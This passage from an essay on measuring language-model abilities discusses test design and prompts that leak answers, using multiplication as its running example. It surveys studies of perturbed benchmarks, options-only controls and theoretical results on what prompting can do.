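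The second rule protects against luck. Suppose a tester tries 24 prompts on the same 20 questions, and the model's real success rate is 50% with each prompt. If the results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one prompt gets 14 or more right. A tester who reports only the best score will then claim 70% or better for a model that gets half the questions right. A program that searches for prompts can produce an even more misleading score, because it may write the answers to its practice questions into the prompt. That prompt will get all of those questions right and be useless for any others.

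Random drawing matters because a tester who picks pairs by hand may favour round numbers without noticing. Bolton and colleagues used all 81 pairs of one-digit numbers, all 810 pairs of a one-digit and a two-digit number, and all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Longer numbers form too many pairs to test them all, so the researchers drew 1,000 or 3,000 pairs at random from each group.

Without the third rule, a tester could drop the questions that went badly. Replies with no clear answer are hard to score. In a study of multiple-choice questions, *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave each such reply a quarter of a mark, the expected score of a random guess among four options, because their unusual prompts were probably at fault. Their conclusions stayed the same when they marked these replies wrong instead. If the two scoring methods disagree, a tester should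 report both results.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model gets all *n* questions right. Call its true success rate *p*, meaning the share of all the questions in the task that it would get right. The chance of *n* correct answers in a row is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is so low that this chance is under 5%, we can reject it as implausible. The lowest rate we can't reject is the one for which *p*ⁿ = 0.05, so:

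95% lower bound on *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Correct answers out of the same number of questions | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

So a model that fails 19 questions out of 20 can still answer a single test question correctly. Ten correct answers in a row are much better evidence, but a model that gets three quarters of the questions right would still manage that about once in 18 attempts. The tester needs 59 questions to reach the 95% bound if the model makes no mistakes, and 93 if it makes one.

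The number of possible questions hardly affects how much a random sample shows about accuracy, so 59 random pairs are as informative about 81 million products as about 81,000. But with 81 million products, a lower bound of 95% on accuracy still allows up to about 4 million wrong answers.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If a tester writes 50 versions of one word problem, and the model solves either all of them or none, 50 correct answers give no more evidence than one.

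### What counts as a new question

The bound applies only to the set of questions the tester drew from. A new question can differ from an old one in several ways, and success on each supports a different claim:

| What changes | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | "What is 6,152 × 3,407?" | The model has a method for four-digit products, not one stored answer |
| The wording | "A depot has 4,738 crates of 2,916 screws. How many screws is that?" | The model can tell when to multiply |
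| The difficulty | Two factors of eight digits each | The method still works on longer numbers |
| The rules | "Here × means multiply, then add 1. What is 4,738 × 2,916?" | The model can follow a stated rule against its habits |

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024. They turned 100 school word problems from the public GSM8K set into templates, then changed the names and numbers to make 50 new versions of each. Across 25 models, accuracy was lower on the new versions, and they concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

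That conclusion now looks too strong. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the models, using a method that accounts for versions of the same problem not being independent. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for that, the researchers found that four of the eight changes were no longer significant. When the models wrote a short program to do the calculation, larger numbers stopped making a significant difference, which means much of the trouble was with arithmetic rather than with working out which calculation to do.

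For two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, the only explanation the researchers found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training text. The researchers tested only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Because they had just 100 original problems to compare against, they could also have missed modest drops in the other twelve models.

Creating versions of a word problem with new numbers no longer requires handmade templates. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes a program that turns a word problem into a formula, chooses other numbers that fit, recalculates the answer and edits the text to match.

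New numbers leave the method unchanged, so a model could pass by applying a memorised method without checking that it fits. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested for this. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One small edit left the original method working, and another small edit broke it. Both edits changed the answer, so a model couldn't pass by repeating the old one. The researchers tested 18 models, and these are four of them:

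| Model | Original problems | Same method works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, a small model for mathematics, seems to have memorised many of its answers. It solved 32.3% of the original problems taken from the benchmark's public training set, but only 5.2% of those from the test set. The stronger models did well when the method still worked.

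The scores in the last column fall partly because the edits broke the original method and partly because they made the problems harder. One original problem asks for the chance that three people picked at random from a round table of ten were in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited version has the three present in a specific order and asks for the chance that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues checked 20 of o1-mini's errors by hand and attributed about 40% of them to this sort of memorisation. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful.

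Rewording a problem does not change its answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that when school problems with a single numerical answer are reworded, a fall in accuracy must come from the model's fragility, since nobody disputes the answer. However, a model that has memorised the answer can still pass, so rewording works best together with new numbers.

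*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) changed Bangla word problems in several ways. Models did best on reworded problems, where OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B got 89.8% right. The top models also scored above 85% when the numbers changed. Most models fell below 80% when the change added a calculation step or turned whole numbers into decimals or fractions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits. Leading models' accuracy stayed above 50% up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy dropped sharply at four, and every model failed at 15.

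A model can fail on long numbers even if it uses the right method to multiply. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² one-digit products, which is 16 for four digits, 64 for eight and 225 for 15. If a model got each product right 99% of the time and made no other mistakes, it would get 85% of four-digit problems right, 53% of eight-digit ones and 10% of 15-digit ones. The pattern in *Beyond Accuracy* is roughly what we would expect from a model that uses the right method with occasional slips, but it doesn't prove that the models work this way.

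*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic in high-school problems, so that a model's ordinary knowledge mostly gives wrong answers. Leading models tended at first to fall back on standard arithmetic, and they found changes that needed several steps of reasoning much harder than a simple change of operation. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found something similar with logic puzzles. The best of its 11 models were nearly perfect on well-known puzzles but did much worse on altered ones, often because they gave the original solution.

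Someone who claims only that a model can multiply doesn't need it to pass a test with changed rules. An accountant asked to add 1 to every product would probably forget now and then, but we wouldn't conclude that she can't multiply.

### The prompt that always answered "bishop"

A prompt can follow all three rules and still score well for a reason that has little to do with what the model has learned. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) showed this with BERT.

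Other researchers had built a test called LAMA from 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or who makes a product. For each kind, they wrote one sentence with a gap for BERT to fill, such as "Dante was born in ___". BERT got 31.1% of the facts right with these handwritten prompts. People took this score as a minimum for what BERT had stored and began to search for prompts that might bring out more.

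Zhong and colleagues used soft prompts. For each kind of fact, their program adjusted a few vectors until BERT did as well as possible on 800 practice facts. They then used the same vectors for every test fact of that kind, none of which had appeared in practice. BERT's score rose to 48.6%.

The practice facts helped with the test facts, so this result doesn't show that BERT had stored many facts that the handwritten prompts missed. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born, but patterns across many practice facts can help you guess. A simple program that always gave the most common practice answer for each kind of fact got 17.3% of the test right without any language model. Another, which linked words in a name to answers, got 24.6%. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

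To find out whether prompts could exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the same search on a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which can't have stored any facts. The soft prompts still got 19.9% right on a slightly reduced test, where the real BERT scored 50.8%. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers came from prompts making it give the most common answer.

Prompts made of words can do the same to the real BERT. An earlier AutoPrompt search for a way to ask what position a person held had produced the words "explorers voting municipal → consecrated". Given this prompt, BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test and scored 27.2%, because just over a quarter of them were bishops. The handwritten prompt scored 8.0%. To prevent this, AutoPrompt had discarded prompts that contained proper nouns or the answer itself, but that did not exclude "consecrated".

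Zhong and colleagues then split the test facts into predictable and unpredictable ones, counting a fact as predictable if at least one of three models fitted to the practice facts got it right. These were the program that linked words to answers and two versions of BERT, one with some of its parameters randomised before training and one with all of them randomised.

| Prompts | All facts | 10,546 predictable facts | 23,493 other facts |
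|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Soft prompts | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The soft prompts gained 34 percentage points over the handwritten ones on the predictable facts but only about 9 on the rest. They probably retrieved some facts that BERT had stored, but far fewer than the overall score suggests. The split is rough, because BERT may have stored some of the predictable facts, and some of the others may follow patterns that none of the three models found.

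New facts weren't a sufficient test because they came from the same source as the practice facts and shared their regularities. Testing on new facts reveals when a prompt has stored the answers to particular questions, but not when it has stored what the answers have in common. The same could happen in arithmetic if a tester asked only for the last digit of each product. A prompt that made the model always answer 0 would be right 27% of the time, because that share of random products ends in 0. With full eight-digit products, no single answer is common enough for this to work.

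The problem has reappeared in a stronger form with newer models. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, also without X-rays, it outperformed every leading model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They changed the model's parameters instead of searching for a prompt, but the held-out questions were inadequate for the same reason.

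Melcer and colleagues' experiment with wrong answers suggests that readable prompts for chat models may be less prone to this.

### Taking the question away

A simple control is to run the same test with the question removed. If the model still scores well above chance, part of its score on the full test may not depend on the question.

In a 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues gave four open models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. Each prompt began with a few worked examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on a test called HellaSwag. People wrote the correct answers in that test and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of an option may have revealed whether it was correct.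 The researchers found no strong evidence that the models had memorised the tests.

All 12 newer models tested in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) also scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports scores of 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%, and 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, with both the image and the question withheld.

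The 2025 study examined the models' written reasoning behind such scores and found some shallow guesses, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or worked out what the question must have been. When they guessed a question on ARC and then picked the right option, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time. Reconstructing a question takes knowledge of the subject, but it is a different skill from answering the question, and the score on the full test mixes the two.

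*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the final question from maths word problems, and GPT-4o still gave the expected answer 36.6% of the time. The paper treats this as a sign of memorisation, and it may be, since the models' reasoning was the same as on the full problems. But a story about prices and quantities often has one obvious question, so some of those answers may come from correctly guessing the missing question.

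Deleting the questions that one model can answer from the options alone can leave many that another model can still answer that way. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, eight times in random orders, and dropped the question if the model chose correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

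A model's chance score isn't always 25%, because models pick some positions more often than others. Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%, because A was correct more often than the other letters. To separate the effect of position from that of content, Ovcharov moved the correct option into each position in turn on 400 questions. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy when the correct option is in a given position is just how often it picks that position. The four accuracies then add up to 100% and average 25%, however unevenly it picks. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 201%, an average of about 50%. Amazon's Nova Pro had a total of 109%, and its average wasn't clearly different from chance.

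Across all 8,128 questions, four of the 18 models that had played no part in the filtering still scored well above chance after allowing for habit: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is one author's study of one exam, but it shows that a test cleaned with one model may still leak to a stronger one. Questions whose options have no content of their own, such as "i and iii", didn't leak at all.

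Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy on image tests when the images were missing. But when *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the images and other media from its 522 visual tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed only four of them on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, mostly questions with two possible answers, where a guess will often be right. A well-made test can therefore be hard to pass without the images, even for one of the strongest current models.

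The control has to leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A tester who announces that something is missing may therefore underestimate how much the model can do without it.

Another version of the control swaps questions instead of removing them. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), which adds a small trained component to a frozen language model, describes pairing each question with the options of a different one. A model that uses the question should then score at chance. The paper also reports that a program that ignores the question and always picks the option most often correct in training scores about 28%. Chance is 25%, so this shortcut gains little.

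For multiplication, the tester could leave out one factor and ask "What is 4,738 × ?". The missing factor could be any of 9,000 four-digit numbers, so a model that relies on the question should almost never print 13,816,008. If it does, the product is coming from somewhere else, such as an instruction in the prompt to print that number.

### What a high score leaves open

These controls detect only the regularities that someone thought to look for. With random four-digit factors this is a minor worry, because we know how the questions are generated and can calculate what any simple shortcut would score. With legal or medical questions, nobody knows all the patterns in the text, and a stronger model may use some that a weaker one did not.

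Controls that remove or swap the question can't measure how much a fixed prompt helps in ways that apply to every question. Suppose the prompt contains the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 and an explanation of long multiplication, followed by the two factors. The table and explanation are the same for every question and contain none of the answers. A model that could only look up entries, add and follow instructions might get nearly all 81 million products right with this prompt, but fail on most of them without the table and explanation. Withholding a factor would still reduce the score to nearly zero, as it should.

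## Prompts that carry the method instead of the answer

When a prompt explains how to multiply, much of a model's success on new inputs may come from the prompt. How much depends on how much work the prompt leaves for the model.

### A table, a program and a written method

Two-digit numbers form only 8,100 ordered pairs, so a prompter could write out every product, from "10 × 10 = 100" to "99 × 99 = 9,801". At about ten tokens a line, the list would be about 81,000 tokens long, which many current models can take in. A tester could then use this same prompt for pairs drawn at random. A model that can find the right line and copy the product would score 100% without doing any arithmetic, because the prompter has already done every multiplication.

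The table is useless as soon as a factor has three digits, and a table for eight-digit numbers would need 8.1 × 10¹⁵ lines.

A program avoids this problem. Here is one that multiplies whole numbers of any length:

1. Set the total to 0.
2. Add the first number to the total.
3. Subtract 1 from the second number.
4. If the second number is still above 0, go back to step 2.
5. Print the total.

A person can write these lines without working out any products. The model has to add, count down and keep track of its place, repeating the loop 2,916 times for 4,738 × 2,916. If it got each repetition right 99.9% of the time, it would finish without a mistake in about 5% of attempts.

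Jojic and colleagues (2023), in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, got OpenAI's GPT-3 models to run programs with loops, including several textbook algorithms. One of their methods was to put a highly repetitive, step-by-step run of the program on one input into the prompt. The models were executing the programs rather than recalling their results.

The third kind of prompt teaches long multiplication the way a school would. The model multiplies 4,738 by each digit of 2,916, shifts the rows into place (28,428; 47,380; 4,264,200; 9,476,000) and adds them up to get 13,816,008. This takes only 16 one-digit products, but the model has to understand instructions written in ordinary language.

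| Prompt | Answers the prompter worked out | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all products | all of them | find a line and copy it |
| Program | none | add, count down, keep its place |
| Written method | none | follow the explanation, multiply single digits, add |
| "Work out this product:" | none | find a method and carry it out |

Testing with longer numbers shows when a model is relying on a table in the prompt, but not when it is relying on a program or written method there, since those work for numbers of any length. To find out whether the model has its own method, a tester has to remove the method from the prompt.

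### One fixed model for every task

Several mathematical results show that it can be a mistake to credit the model even when one prompt works for every question, and so cannot have been tailored to any one of them.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues, in *On the Turing Completeness of Prompting*, designed a single transformer that can carry out any computable task, meaning any task a computer program could do given enough time and memory. Each task has its own prompt, and the same prompt makes the model give the right output for every input.

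Their model works as an interpreter. The prompt contains a program for a very simple imaginary computer, which reads and writes symbols on two tapes. The model prints a record of the computer's first step, reads that record, prints the next step, and continues until it reaches the answer. The model's vocabulary has 23 symbols. In one example, the prompt is a line of these symbols that tells the model how to check whether brackets balance. Given two brackets that face the same way, the model prints a series of steps and then 0, for "no".

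Multiplication is computable, so some prompt makes this model multiply numbers of any length. A different prompt makes it sort a list. Qiu and colleagues set its parameters by hand and put nothing about multiplication into them. The model can only carry out programs. It is idealised, because the precision of its internal numbers has to grow, though slowly, with the length of the inputs and computations.

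Other results concern continuous functions, which have no sudden jumps. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head can come as close as you like to any such function if the prompter supplies the right prefix, a soft prompt that goes straight into the attention layer. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, his doctoral thesis, gives the definition behind this. A design is universal in his sense if there are fixed parameters θ for which the following holds:

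for every function *f* and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a prompt *p* such that |*M*(*p*, *x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ ε for every input *x*

Here *M*(*p*, *x*) is the output of the model with parameters θ. The definition fixes θ before the function and the tolerance, so θ can't depend on either. To get a closer approximation, the prompter can only write a longer prompt.

Petrov had set out to prove the opposite. He first showed that a prefix can't change the relative weight an attention head gives to the words of the user's text. Suppose a head gives one word 60% of its weight and another 20%. If a prefix draws half of the weight to itself, those shares fall to 30% and 10%, but the first word still gets three times as much as the second. The prefix can only scale down the head's old output and add something of its own. In his experiments, prefixes also failed to teach entirely new tasks that models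 learned easily when he adjusted the same number of their parameters instead. He concluded at that stage that prompts can bring out or combine trained skills but may be unable to teach new ones.

The two results are compatible because the universal construction doesn't require the model to process the user's text in a new way. The prompt stores the function, and the input attends to the prompt, so the model can look the function up.

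*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji et al., 2025) describes another mechanism, in which a soft prompt holds the settings of a second, "virtual" neural network that the transformer imitates. For a function of *p* variables that can be differentiated β times, a prompt of length proportional to ε^(−*p*/2β) is enough for an error of ε. When β = 1, making the error ten times smaller lengthens this prompt about 10 times for two variables and about 10,000 times for eight.

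### A network that nobody has trained

A critic could argue that prompting a hand-built model merely directs a general ability, because someone chose the parameters to include a useful mechanism. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) avoids this objection by using a one-layer network whose weights are all drawn at random and never trained. It proves that, with probability 1, there are soft prompts that make the network approximate any suitably smooth function. The prompt depends on the function and the particular random weights, but not on the query, which is the input at which the user wants the function's value.

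The construction starts from a set of samples, which are inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ whose function values *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the prompter already has. It estimates the value at a new input by averaging the known values and giving nearby samples more weight. Statisticians have used this method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, since 1964:

estimate at *x* = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = exp(−|*x* − *x*ᵢ|² / 2*h*²)

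The number *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the function is squaring, the samples are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 with their squares, and *h* is 0.5. For the query 3.4, the sample at 3 gets 59% of the weight, the one at 4 gets 39%, and almost all the rest goes to 2 and 5. The weighted average of the squares is 11.75, and the true value is 11.56.

Attention also computes a weighted average, and its weights also come from exponentials. Hsu and Lai use one prompt vector for each sample and choose it so that the network reproduces the formula:

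- **The score.** Attention turns the query and a prompt vector into a score, then takes the exponential of the score as the weight. Expanding the square in the formula gives −|*x*|²/2*h*² + *x*·*x*ᵢ/*h*² − |*x*ᵢ|²/2*h*². The first term is the same for all samples and cancels in the division, so the score only has to equal the other two.
- **The value.** When the network reads the *i*-th prompt vector, it has to get *y*ᵢ.
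- **The query's own weight.** The network also gives some weight to the query itself, which the formula doesn't include. Adding a large constant to the scores of all the prompt vectors makes that share negligible.

Each prompt vector must satisfy two more linear equations than the input has coordinates, and it has many more adjustable numbers than equations. In most of the experiments, the input had three coordinates, so each vector had 256 numbers to satisfy five equations. Because the weights are random, the equations are independent with probability 1, so a solution exists.

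The error falls as the prompt gets longer. If *n* is the number of prompt vectors, *d* the dimension of the space the inputs come from, and α a measure of smoothness between 0 and 1, the average squared error shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor, at least as fast as:

*n*^(−2α/(2α + *d*))

For the smoothest case, α = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors when *d* = 1, four times as many when *d* = 2, and 64 times as many when *d* = 10.

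Hsu and Lai tested this on a function on the surface of a sphere, where *d* = 2, using noisy samples and ten random draws. The prompted networks were almost indistinguishable from the estimator, and the error fell at about the predicted rate. They also trained the weights of the same kind of network without any prompt. Its error stayed at about 1 however many samples they used, because one attention head with a single input can only compute a straight-line relationship.

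The prompted network passes a test of generality. The prompt stays fixed while the queries are new and random, and the answers vary with the query, which they mostly didn't do in Zhong and colleagues' random network. But the prompted network's weights are also random. Everything specific to the function came from the samples, and the network contributes only a general way of comparing and averaging.

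The product of two numbers is a smooth function of them, so some soft prompts make a random network multiply approximately. To make the network multiply exactly, a prompter could use one vector for each of the 81 million pairs and set *h* so small that only the matching sample gets any real weight, but that prompt would again be a multiplication table, written in vectors.

If Harding and Sharadin's account counts the soft prompt as a background condition, the random network seems to pass their test for trying, because its output changes with the query in the right way. The account would then imply that an untrained network can compute every smooth function. To avoid this, the account needs a limit on what a background condition may contain.

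### The gap between vectors and words

Most of these results are about prompts made of vectors, but chat users type words. Hsu and Lai's prompter has to know the network's weights, and the prompt vectors grow longer as the approximation improves. Hsu and Lai note that searching for word prompts is hard because the problem is discrete. Their network also lacks most of the parts of a real language model, including its many layers.

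Petrov shows by counting how much weaker word prompts can be than vectors. Suppose that questions, answers and prompts are all one token long and the vocabulary has *V* tokens. There are *V*ⱽ ways of assigning answers to questions but only *V* prompts, so prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the assignments. In a transformer that he designed for the purpose, a single vector can encode any of them. The vector has *V* entries, and the *i*-th entry is the answer to question *i*, written as a number and divided by *V*, so the transformer only has to read off the right entry.

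Qiu and colleagues' design does use discrete tokens, but they built it by hand. No result covers the practical case of a model trained on ordinary text and prompted in words. Petrov lists as an open question whether such models are universal in his sense. His proof for transformers also needs inputs of unlimited size, which the normalisation layers in real models prevent. In their survey of this work, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) add that proving that a prompt exists doesn't mean anybody can find it in practice. The surjectivity theorem has the same limitation.

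So if a fixed prompt succeeds on new inputs, it doesn't follow that the skill was in the weights. The theory doesn't prove, however, that you could teach a given chat model any method through a prompt.

### Rocks, waterfalls and chess

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that any ordinary object, such as a rock, carries out every simple computation. A rock's temperature and the positions of its atoms keep changing, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. You can therefore label its states over ten seconds with the ten steps of a calculation, and under that labelling the rock has carried out the calculation. John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), suggesting that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar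 because some pattern in its molecules matches the program. He concluded that whether something computes depends on the observer.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels cover only the states the rock actually went through. To carry out a computation, an object would also have to go through the right steps if it started in a different state. Chalmers conceded that this isn't enough, because a rock with something like a clock and a dial attached could meet the condition for the simplest computations. He also required that the parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the object, and that these affect each other in the right way.

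Chalmers's first condition rules out the copy prompt, which produces the same number whatever the question, but not a prompt containing the full table, which gives the right answer to any question the tester might have asked.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To use the waterfall, you would have to translate the position on the board into a state of the water, then translate a later state of the water back into a move. Aaronson objects that all the chess computation happens in the translation, because nobody could write it without working out the moves. He suggests testing the claim by comparing the best chess program that can consult the waterfall with the best one that can't. If the second plays as well with about the same time and memory, the waterfall contributes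 nothing to the chess.

### Counting the work outside the model

The same comparison works for prompts. Count all the computing that has to happen outside the model, including any that the prompter does with a calculator, and ask whether access to the model makes the task cheaper. Here is the count for 1,000 random four-digit products, which would take 1,000 multiplications without the model:

| Prompt | Work outside the model | What the model saves |
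|---|---|---|
| Separate copy prompts | 1,000 multiplications | nothing |
| Optimised prompts | 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 searches | less than nothing |
| One prompt with the full table | 81 million multiplications | less than nothing |
| Written method | one explanation | all 1,000 multiplications |
| "Work out this product:" | none | all 1,000 multiplications, and the method |

Optimised prompts do worst when only one product is needed, because a search like Cherepanova and Zou's can take 256,000 runs of the model and must be given the correct product before it starts.

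A table can be worth making if people reuse it often enough. But the prompter also has the table and could look up the answers directly, so the model saves only the lookup. Similarly, the prompter of Hsu and Lai's network already has the samples and could compute the weighted average with a few lines of code.

The test has to count the calculator's computation as work done outside the model. Otherwise, a prompter with a calculator could always multiply with little effort, so the model would seem to contribute nothing even when it multiplies perfectly. Aaronson avoids this problem by comparing whole programs, in which every multiplication counts as work.

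The test is better at showing what a model contributes than at deciding whether it is able or unable. When the prompt gives the written method, the test shows that the model contributes the 16,000 one-digit products and the adding, but not the knowledge of how to combine them.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to, say, an hour long. Programmers have worked these out in advance. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. It could pass for an intelligent person during that hour, but Block held that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces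 its behaviour and not only on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build that machine, because its table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. But a table of every product of two four-digit numbers is easy to build. At four bytes per product, it takes up 324 megabytes. The same table for eight-digit numbers would need about 57,000 terabytes.

Block might agree with Harding and Sharadin that a model with the four-digit multiplication table in its weights can multiply, and still deny that there is any intelligence behind it. That question matters less when the table is in the prompt. Without the prompt, the model with the table in its weights still gives the products but the other model doesn't, so the skill, whatever we call it, doesn't belong to the second model.

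A multiplication table grows a hundredfold with each digit added to both factors, while a method for multiplying stays the same length. A model that succeeds on numbers too long for any table to cover must be using something shorter than a table, whether it comes from the weights or from the prompt.

### Where teaching ends and eliciting begins

Elicitation gets a model to show a skill it already has, while teaching gives it a skill it lacked, even if it loses that skill when the prompt is removed.

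By one clear test, a model has a skill if some prompt that doesn't contain the method brings it out. "Take your time and show your working" doesn't explain how to multiply, so a model that succeeds with that prompt already had a method. A page on shifting rows and carrying digits does contain the method, so success with it doesn't show whether the model could have multiplied without it.

Whether a prompt supplies a method or only reminds the model of one depends on the model as well as on the prompt. "Multiply by each digit in turn and add the rows" is only a reminder if the model already knows long multiplication. Testers can often find out whether it does by asking the model to write the instructions itself. If a fresh copy of the model succeeds with those instructions, the model didn't need the prompter's explanation.

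The other view is that prompts differ only in how much information they supply. One model needs three words, another needs a hint about the rows, and a third needs the full method with the multiplication table up to 9 × 9. The model of Qiu and colleagues needs a complete program, and Hsu and Lai's random network needs a vector for every sample. The length of the shortest prompt that works is a rough measure of what the model lacks, and no obvious length separates models that have the skill from models that lack it. Worked examples are especially hard to classify, because they can show a model which of its skills to use or show it a procedure it has never seen.

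Petrov mentions the translation of Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book, so models can have learned very little of it in training. When researchers put parts of the book into the prompt, large commercial models came close to human performance at translating it. Later work found that the models relied on the book's example sentences and their translations, and made little effective use of the grammar explanations. So the prompt supplied the knowledge, but much of it as matched pairs, which are closer to the table than to the written method.

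The graded view seems to fit most cases better, but a model that copies a supplied answer shows none of the skill of finding it. When the prompt gives help short of the answer, the most accurate claim about the model's ability includes that help. For example, anyone can check the claim "This model can multiply four-digit numbers when the prompt explains long multiplication", and readers can see from it that the method came from the prompt.

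Such a claim can still be impressive, because following instructions is itself a skill. A random network given the written method in English would print gibberish. A model that succeeds has to understand the explanation, apply it to numbers that aren't in it, and keep track of 16 small products without losing a digit. It could probably use the same skill to follow a tax form or a recipe. Anyone who wants to know what people can do with the model should count this in full, since users can paste in a method too.

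A tester can find out whether a model is using the method in the prompt or its own by planting a mistake in the method. Suppose the multiplication table in the prompt gives 8 × 6 as 46 instead of 48. A model that follows the prompt will get 13,816,006 for 4,738 × 2,916. A model that prints the correct answer, 13,816,008, must have known that 8 × 6 is 48 or used another method. As with planted wrong answers, though, a model that prints the wrong number may still be able to multiply.

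## When a single output is good evidence

A test on new inputs needs a task that has many inputs, and some tasks have only one. A conjecture asks for one proof, a password is one string, and a song has one set of lyrics. If a model prints any of these, the tester can't draw more cases at random from the same task. A single output can still be strong evidence if three conditions hold:

1. Chance can't plausibly explain the output, counting every attempt that anybody made.
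2. Neither the prompt nor the choice among attempts supplied the answer.
3. The claimed skill is no wider than the output supports.

A single correct output is good evidence of a skill when chance and outside help have been ruled out, because a model that has the skill is then much more likely to produce the output than a model that lacks it. Even so, the output is evidence only of the skill needed to produce it.

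### Counting the guesses

A program that picks eight-digit numbers at random has one chance in 90 million of printing 13,816,008 on a single try. With *k* different guesses among *N* possible answers, the chance that one of them is right is *k*/*N*. For 1,000 guesses:

1,000 / 90,000,000 = 1 / 90,000

If a tester asks a model the bare question 1,000 times and one output is the correct product, blind guessing is still a poor explanation. For a yes-or-no question, though, two different guesses always include the right answer.

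Few models guess blindly, though. Suppose a model can't multiply but can estimate a product to within 1%, and can use rules it has learned to work out that the product ends in 08 and is divisible by 9. About 276,000 numbers lie within 1% of the true product, and one in 900 of them has both properties, which leaves about 307 candidates. Ten different guesses from that list would include the product about 3% of the time, and 1,000 outputs could cover the whole list. The tester should calculate how often a good estimator would succeed, since that is the model most easily mistaken for one that can multiply.

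People who announce a striking output often leave out how many attempts it took. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes on open problems but not its failures. They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

### What a choice among attempts can supply

Someone who runs a model 1,000 times and keeps the correct product has to recognise it, perhaps with a calculator, so they have the answer, just like the writer of a copy prompt. But choosing among 1,000 outputs supplies much less information than writing the answer into the prompt. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of 90 million takes about 26. The chooser can supply at most 10 of those 26 bits, and the other 16, which correspond to the one-in-90,000 figure, have to come from the model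 or from luck.

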